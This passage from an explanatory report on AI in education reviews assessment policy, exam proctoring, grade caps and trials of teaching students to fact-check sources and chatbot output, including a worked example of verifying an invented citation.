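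TEQSA has been moving from advice towards enforcement. Its *TAFE Talks* (2025) says the regulator will increasingly consider how well institutions manage AI risks when it registers them and accredits their courses. Lodge's *From Compass to Map* gives 2026 as the year of the change to a regulatory approach.

### Do students learn more or cheat less after a switch?

Marks tend to fall when teachers start supervising exams. This suggests that the new marks are harder to fake, but it doesn't establish that students learn more or cheat less elsewhere. Some computing teachers hope that high-stakes exams will push students to study properly, but *To Police or to Guide* points out that students may not know how.

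The case for MIT's menu, Sydney's lanes and records of drafting so far rests on argument and professional judgment, without before-and-after figures on misconduct or learning. Ansari's policy documents can't supply those figures because they record what universities say, not what staff and students do.

Experiments in real courses are difficult to run. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) describes a Hungarian course that randomly assigned students to two groups with different conditions. Students' complaints reached the state secretary for higher education, and the teachers had to merge the groups for the final exam. The teachers concluded that uncontrolled AI use leaves students disengaged and with a poor understanding of the material, but the merger removed the cleanest comparison between the groups.

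The best school-level evidence concerns learning rather than a change of assessment. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school maths pupils. Those with unguided access to AI did much better on practice problems but worse on an exam without AI in the same session, so grading the practice would have rewarded the pupils who learned least.

Schools can supervise writing more easily than universities because teachers already spend most of the day in a room with their pupils. An English teacher can have a class of 30 write an essay in front of her without booking a hall. Individual conversations are no easier to arrange than at a university, since ten minutes with each pupil in five such classes would take 25 hours.

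### Monitoring software, large classes and capped grades

Webcam monitoring software may help teachers supervise large or online classes. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of 648 students in two online courses, where average scores were 18.6 and 13.5 percentage points lower with webcam monitoring than in earlier terms without it. The researchers thought the cameras had deterred cheating, but acknowledged that the stress of being recorded might explain some of the gap.

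The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that monitor students during tests as "high-risk", which means they are legal but subject to extra obligations. The act has also banned emotion recognition in education since February 2025, according to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*. A program meant to detect guilt or nervousness in a student's face would fall under that ban. MIT's committee is also wary of "lockdown" browsers, which block other programs during a test. It says the current ones are buggy and feel like surveillance, and it prefers in-person supervision.

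That preference is expensive to follow in large classes. The committee expects its proposals to need more teaching assistants, class time and rooms, and asks whether MIT should limit class sizes. Sydney suggests that its large first-year courses could replace some of their separate secure tasks with one for the whole year. A university that can't afford more staff and rooms or smaller classes will probably hold more timed written exams, even if it would prefer other assessments.

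Universities also disagree about whether to limit top grades. Harvard will cap the number of As for undergraduates from autumn 2027 because of broader concerns about grade inflation, Higher Ed Dive reports. MIT's committee advises against caps. It argues that scarcer As would increase the temptation to use AI to get one, and it discussed whether much of the incentive to cheat would disappear if MIT had no grades. Neither position is based on a test of how caps affect AI use.

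A cap on A grades can also deny honest students an A because others cheated. Suppose that 25 students in a class of 100 deserve an A, and that 10 others submit chatbot essays of the same standard. Without a cap, all 35 get an A. With a cap of 25, ten of them miss out, and if the marker can't tell the essays apart, about seven of those ten will be honest. If the grade came from a supervised exam instead, most of the ten cheats would not do well enough to compete for an A.

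## Can students be taught to verify what they read?

Students can learn to check sources, and a few lessons can improve their results on a test soon afterwards, but making the habit last is harder. Several effects disappeared within weeks or months, although a four-month course in India still had an effect four months later. Researchers have barely begun to test whether this teaching helps with text from chatbots.

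### What each approach asks a student to do

Lateral reading means judging a source by looking up what others say about it elsewhere. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, describes earlier research in which dubious websites fooled historians and undergraduates far more easily than they did professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers opened new tabs and searched for whoever was behind the site. The International Life Sciences Institute, for example, describes itself as a nonprofit that works to improve health. A student who reads only its website will learn little more, but a few seconds of searching shows that giant food companies back it.

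Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested a course that teaches students lateral reading in four steps: look for trusted coverage of the claim, find the original, investigate the source, and start again if they get stuck. With older checklists, students examine the page itself for features such as a recent date or a scholarly reference list, which an LLM can easily supply.

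Inoculation exposes students to weakened examples of misleading techniques so that they recognise them later. In *Bad News*, a free online game, players run a fake news outlet and win followers using six such techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. This approach seems better suited to propaganda than to chatbots' mistakes, since a wrong statistic in a calm paragraph uses none of the six. Gerges (2026) adapts the idea in *Inoculating students against AI-generated scientific misinformation* by having students evaluate an AI-generated summary, verify its references and then discuss how it misled them.

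AI literacy teaching covers how LLMs produce text, why they make mistakes and how to question their answers. It overlaps with lateral reading. In *AI Chatbot Claims*, a free school lesson from the Digital Inquiry Group, students learn how chatbots work and then use lateral reading to investigate a chatbot's claims.

### Checking one paragraph

Kalamazoo College advises students to split AI text into small claims and evaluate each one separately. Suppose a student's chatbot cites an invented article as the source for the claim that differences in trust are associated with four fifths of the variation in income per head between countries. The student would need to check both whether the article exists and whether the claim is true.

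She first checks whether the article exists. The reference gives a journal, a volume and page numbers, so she opens that volume's contents page on the journal's website. If a different article is on those pages, the reference is wrong. Searching for the title is quicker but less reliable, because Google Scholar can list an invented article that other papers have cited, as it did with the one attributed to Williamson. An entry with no abstract and no link shows only that somebody has cited the work.

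Checking the parts of a reference separately doesn't work either. CSUN's *Evaluate GenAI output*, a university guide, shows a chatbot's list of sources on *The Great Gatsby* in which the authors and book collections are real, but none of the articles exist.

Next she checks whether the source supports the paragraph's claim. The cited article was invented, but the figure could still be right, so she has to look for a real source. If the chatbot had cited Algan's chapter instead, the reference would have passed the first check, and she would then have had to find the relevant passage, which gives the share as one fifth.

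Finally, she looks for an independent estimate, preferably by different researchers using different data. A web page that repeats "four fifths" without a source doesn't count, because it may come from the same chatbot. Two estimates can differ slightly without either being wrong, since the share depends on which countries and years a researcher includes, but a gap as wide as one fifth to four fifths needs an explanation.

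Students can't use one of the four moves, investigating the source, in the same way on AI text. They can look up who runs a website, but a chatbot's paragraph has no author whose reputation they can check. Practice with websites may therefore help less with AI text than teachers hope. Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, is more optimistic and recommends lateral reading for both.

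### Trials of lateral reading

Later research builds on a trial by Sam Wineburg, Sarah McGrew and colleagues, summarised in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*. In spring 2019, about 500 students at six high schools in an American city were taking a compulsory government course, and half of them had six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading as part of it. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes, not individual students. By the end of the semester, the trained students did twice as well as before on a test of spotting dubious websites.

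The doubling is relative to the students' own earlier scores, not the control group's, and the students still earned only half of the possible points. Their teachers had also received training, so a school that only hands out the lesson plans might see a smaller gain.

Brodsky and colleagues studied first-year students at an American university. They compared 136 students whose civics course included six sessions on fact-checking with 94 students who had the same teachers but no such sessions. In the only follow-up test, about two weeks after the last session, the trained students were more likely to read laterally and to judge sources correctly. Students who attempted more of the online exercises were more likely to improve, either because practice helps or because more motivated students do more of them.

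The largest reported change comes from CTRL-F, a Canadian school programme. CTRL-F's *The Evidence* says that students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% after it, with no decline six weeks later. But only 316 of the 2,278 students who took the course were in classes with a matched control group, and 994 took a delayed test, according to Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*.

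Short training for adults has been less effective. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. Training in lateral reading and in a method of searching for specific claims both produced small improvements, some of which could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group, which had also improved.

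### Do the effects last?

Inoculation also works best on an immediate test. In *Enhancing Media Literacy in Higher Education*, Mateus, Etesse and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Peruvian university students to play *Bad News* or Tetris. Immediately afterwards, the *Bad News* players rated misleading posts as less reliable. However, the final analysis included only 301 of the 512 students who took part in at least one stage. In *Bad News in the civics classroom*, Axelsson, Nygren and colleagues found that 516 Swedish students got better at recognising manipulation techniques after playing the game.

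*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025) cites earlier studies that found immediate effects of about 0.3 standard deviations for the game and 0.65 for the News Evaluator, a fact-checking workshop. An effect of 0.65 would move an average student ahead of about 74% of untrained classmates.

They then looked for effects at a Swedish upper secondary school after about three months. Some classes had spent one lesson on the game, others had spent one on the workshop, and a control group had done neither. The 459 students who completed both tests showed no clear benefit from the game or the workshop. Only 13% of the workshop group used a search engine or similar tool while judging the posts, compared with 12% before the workshop. Some classes also had lessons about misinformation in subjects such as history and science,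 but these had no detectable effect either.

This result does not clearly show that the effect faded, because the researchers did not test students right after the lesson. The lesson may never have worked at this school. The study could also have missed a lasting effect as large as the game's usual immediate one, because the control group had only 79 students and the margins of error were around 0.3 standard deviations.

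Other research suggests that the effects fade. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites an effect in the United States that fell from 0.95 to 0.28 standard deviations within a week. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, the effect of the game *Bad News* lasted at least three months when researchers tested people regularly, but was no longer significant after two months without regular tests. The tests probably served as practice. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* also supports reminding people of what they learned.

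The most encouraging long-term result comes from a much longer course. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a state agency in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, to test a four-month course on health misinformation. The trial included more than 13,500 teenagers in 583 villages. According to PoliSciData, students who were offered the course became better at telling true health claims from false ones, and the effect was still there four months later. They also became better at judging political claims, which the course had not focused on, and their parents improved too.

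A plausible explanation is that months of teaching build a habit that one lesson doesn't. But the trials also differ in country, age group and test, and none compared a long course with a short one. The published results may also be too favourable. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* warns that studies of health literacy teaching that find no effect may remain unpublished.

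### Lessons about chatbots

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how LLMs work and fail, and had pupils practise judging and improving a chatbot's answers. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information it needed.

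Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor questions, compared with 67% for the others. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely as the others to ask a follow-up question (59% against 28%). Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

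These pupils learned to notice an inadequate answer, which is different from catching a false one. The researchers deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources, so the trial can't show whether a workshop would lead anyone to look up a reference.

A short lesson on ChatGPT did not reduce students' reliance on its wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian final-year school students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with a ChatGPT recommendation for each. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

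| Text | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Longer text on limitations and use | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

Only the fall in the first column was larger than chance would easily explain. The longer text made students reject more of ChatGPT's advice, but if anything they became worse at choosing which advice to reject. The study was very small, and students spent only about four minutes on the longer text. Choosing to solve a puzzle alone also counted as rejecting the advice, so some students may simply have wanted to try the puzzle themselves.

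### Better judgment, or more doubt?

Critics fear that this kind of teaching, like some warnings about AI, makes students more suspicious without improving their judgment, as in the Estonian result. Students who only became more suspicious would score better on a test containing only false items, so a fair test also includes true ones.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants to distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion of news in general. Games and videos both made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. However, Mateus and colleagues cite research in which some inoculation games also lowered trust in accurate news, and another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments,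 found that inoculation increased suspicion without improving judgment.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

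Lateral reading should carry less of this risk, because a search can confirm a claim as well as refute it. The German trial is consistent with this. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones, and neither method backfired.

Most people may not need much help to spot ordinary fake news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined studies with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. When asked, they rated true news as much more accurate than false news and leaned slightly towards doubt. The paper suggests that motivation may matter more than skill. That seems less true of chatbots' mistakes, which can be much harder to see. Most of the British business students missed the error in ChatGPT's econometrics, even with marks at stake.

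### What schools and libraries have adopted

Official guidance on AI literacy has moved faster than the trials. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025, consulted more than 2,000 people and launched the final version in June 2026, according to their *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists the framework's four domains as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. These contain 22 competences, and misinformation is one of several themes that run through all of them.

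An AI literacy framework describes what students should learn, so there is little to evaluate until schools turn it into lessons. KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports that the OECD's PISA tests, which compare 15-year-olds across countries, will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029. The results will show which countries' students do well, but not whether lessons based on the framework were the reason.

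National media literacy programmes are older, but few people have taken part in them. *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025) describes Canadian funding for 50 projects and an Australian advertising campaign that told voters to "stop and consider". It also cites a 2021 survey of 11 countries in which only 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received relevant training in online tools. Amar and colleagues say that no study before their trial had rigorously evaluated sustained classroom teaching against misinformation. Wineburg's trial is a partial exception if six lessons count as sustained.

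University libraries have mostly responded with guides. *Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine* (Yang and Lackie, 2026) reviews the criteria that 80 libraries offer for evaluating AI output. The review shows what libraries recommend, but not whether students follow the advice or catch more errors when they do.

Asking students or teachers whether the training helped is a poor substitute for testing them. In the French trial, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes were almost unrelated to their scores. Yet Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, say that the evidence for training teachers in AI comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

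### Can readers carry the burden?

Training can help students check what they read faster and more reliably, but they still can't check text as fast as a chatbot writes it. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), written for librarians, accepts that lateral reading can work but objects that it relies on students' willpower every time they read. It proposes helping students redesign their information environments so that they come across better material to begin with.

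This is sensible for news and social media, where people can choose what to follow, but it helps less with an essay, because a student needs specific facts from sources she doesn't yet know. Teachers can give students some motivation to check their sources by awarding marks for it, for example by asking for a link to each source and the sentence that supports the claim.

Institutions also depend on readers who check what they read. In the Hong Kong case, the university and the journal acted only after people pointed out the false references online. Such readers can be useful even if they are rare. If each reader of a paper has a 1% chance of looking up a particular invented reference, the chance that at least one of 50 readers does so is about 40%. If training raises each reader's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one looks it up rises to about 64%. Other readers benefit if that person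 reports the problem and the journal corrects it.

A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so no journal editor or librarian sees its mistakes. If that reader has a 2% chance of checking the answer, the chance that anyone checks it is also 2%. The developer can reduce the number of errors, but only the reader can find out whether the answer she received is true.
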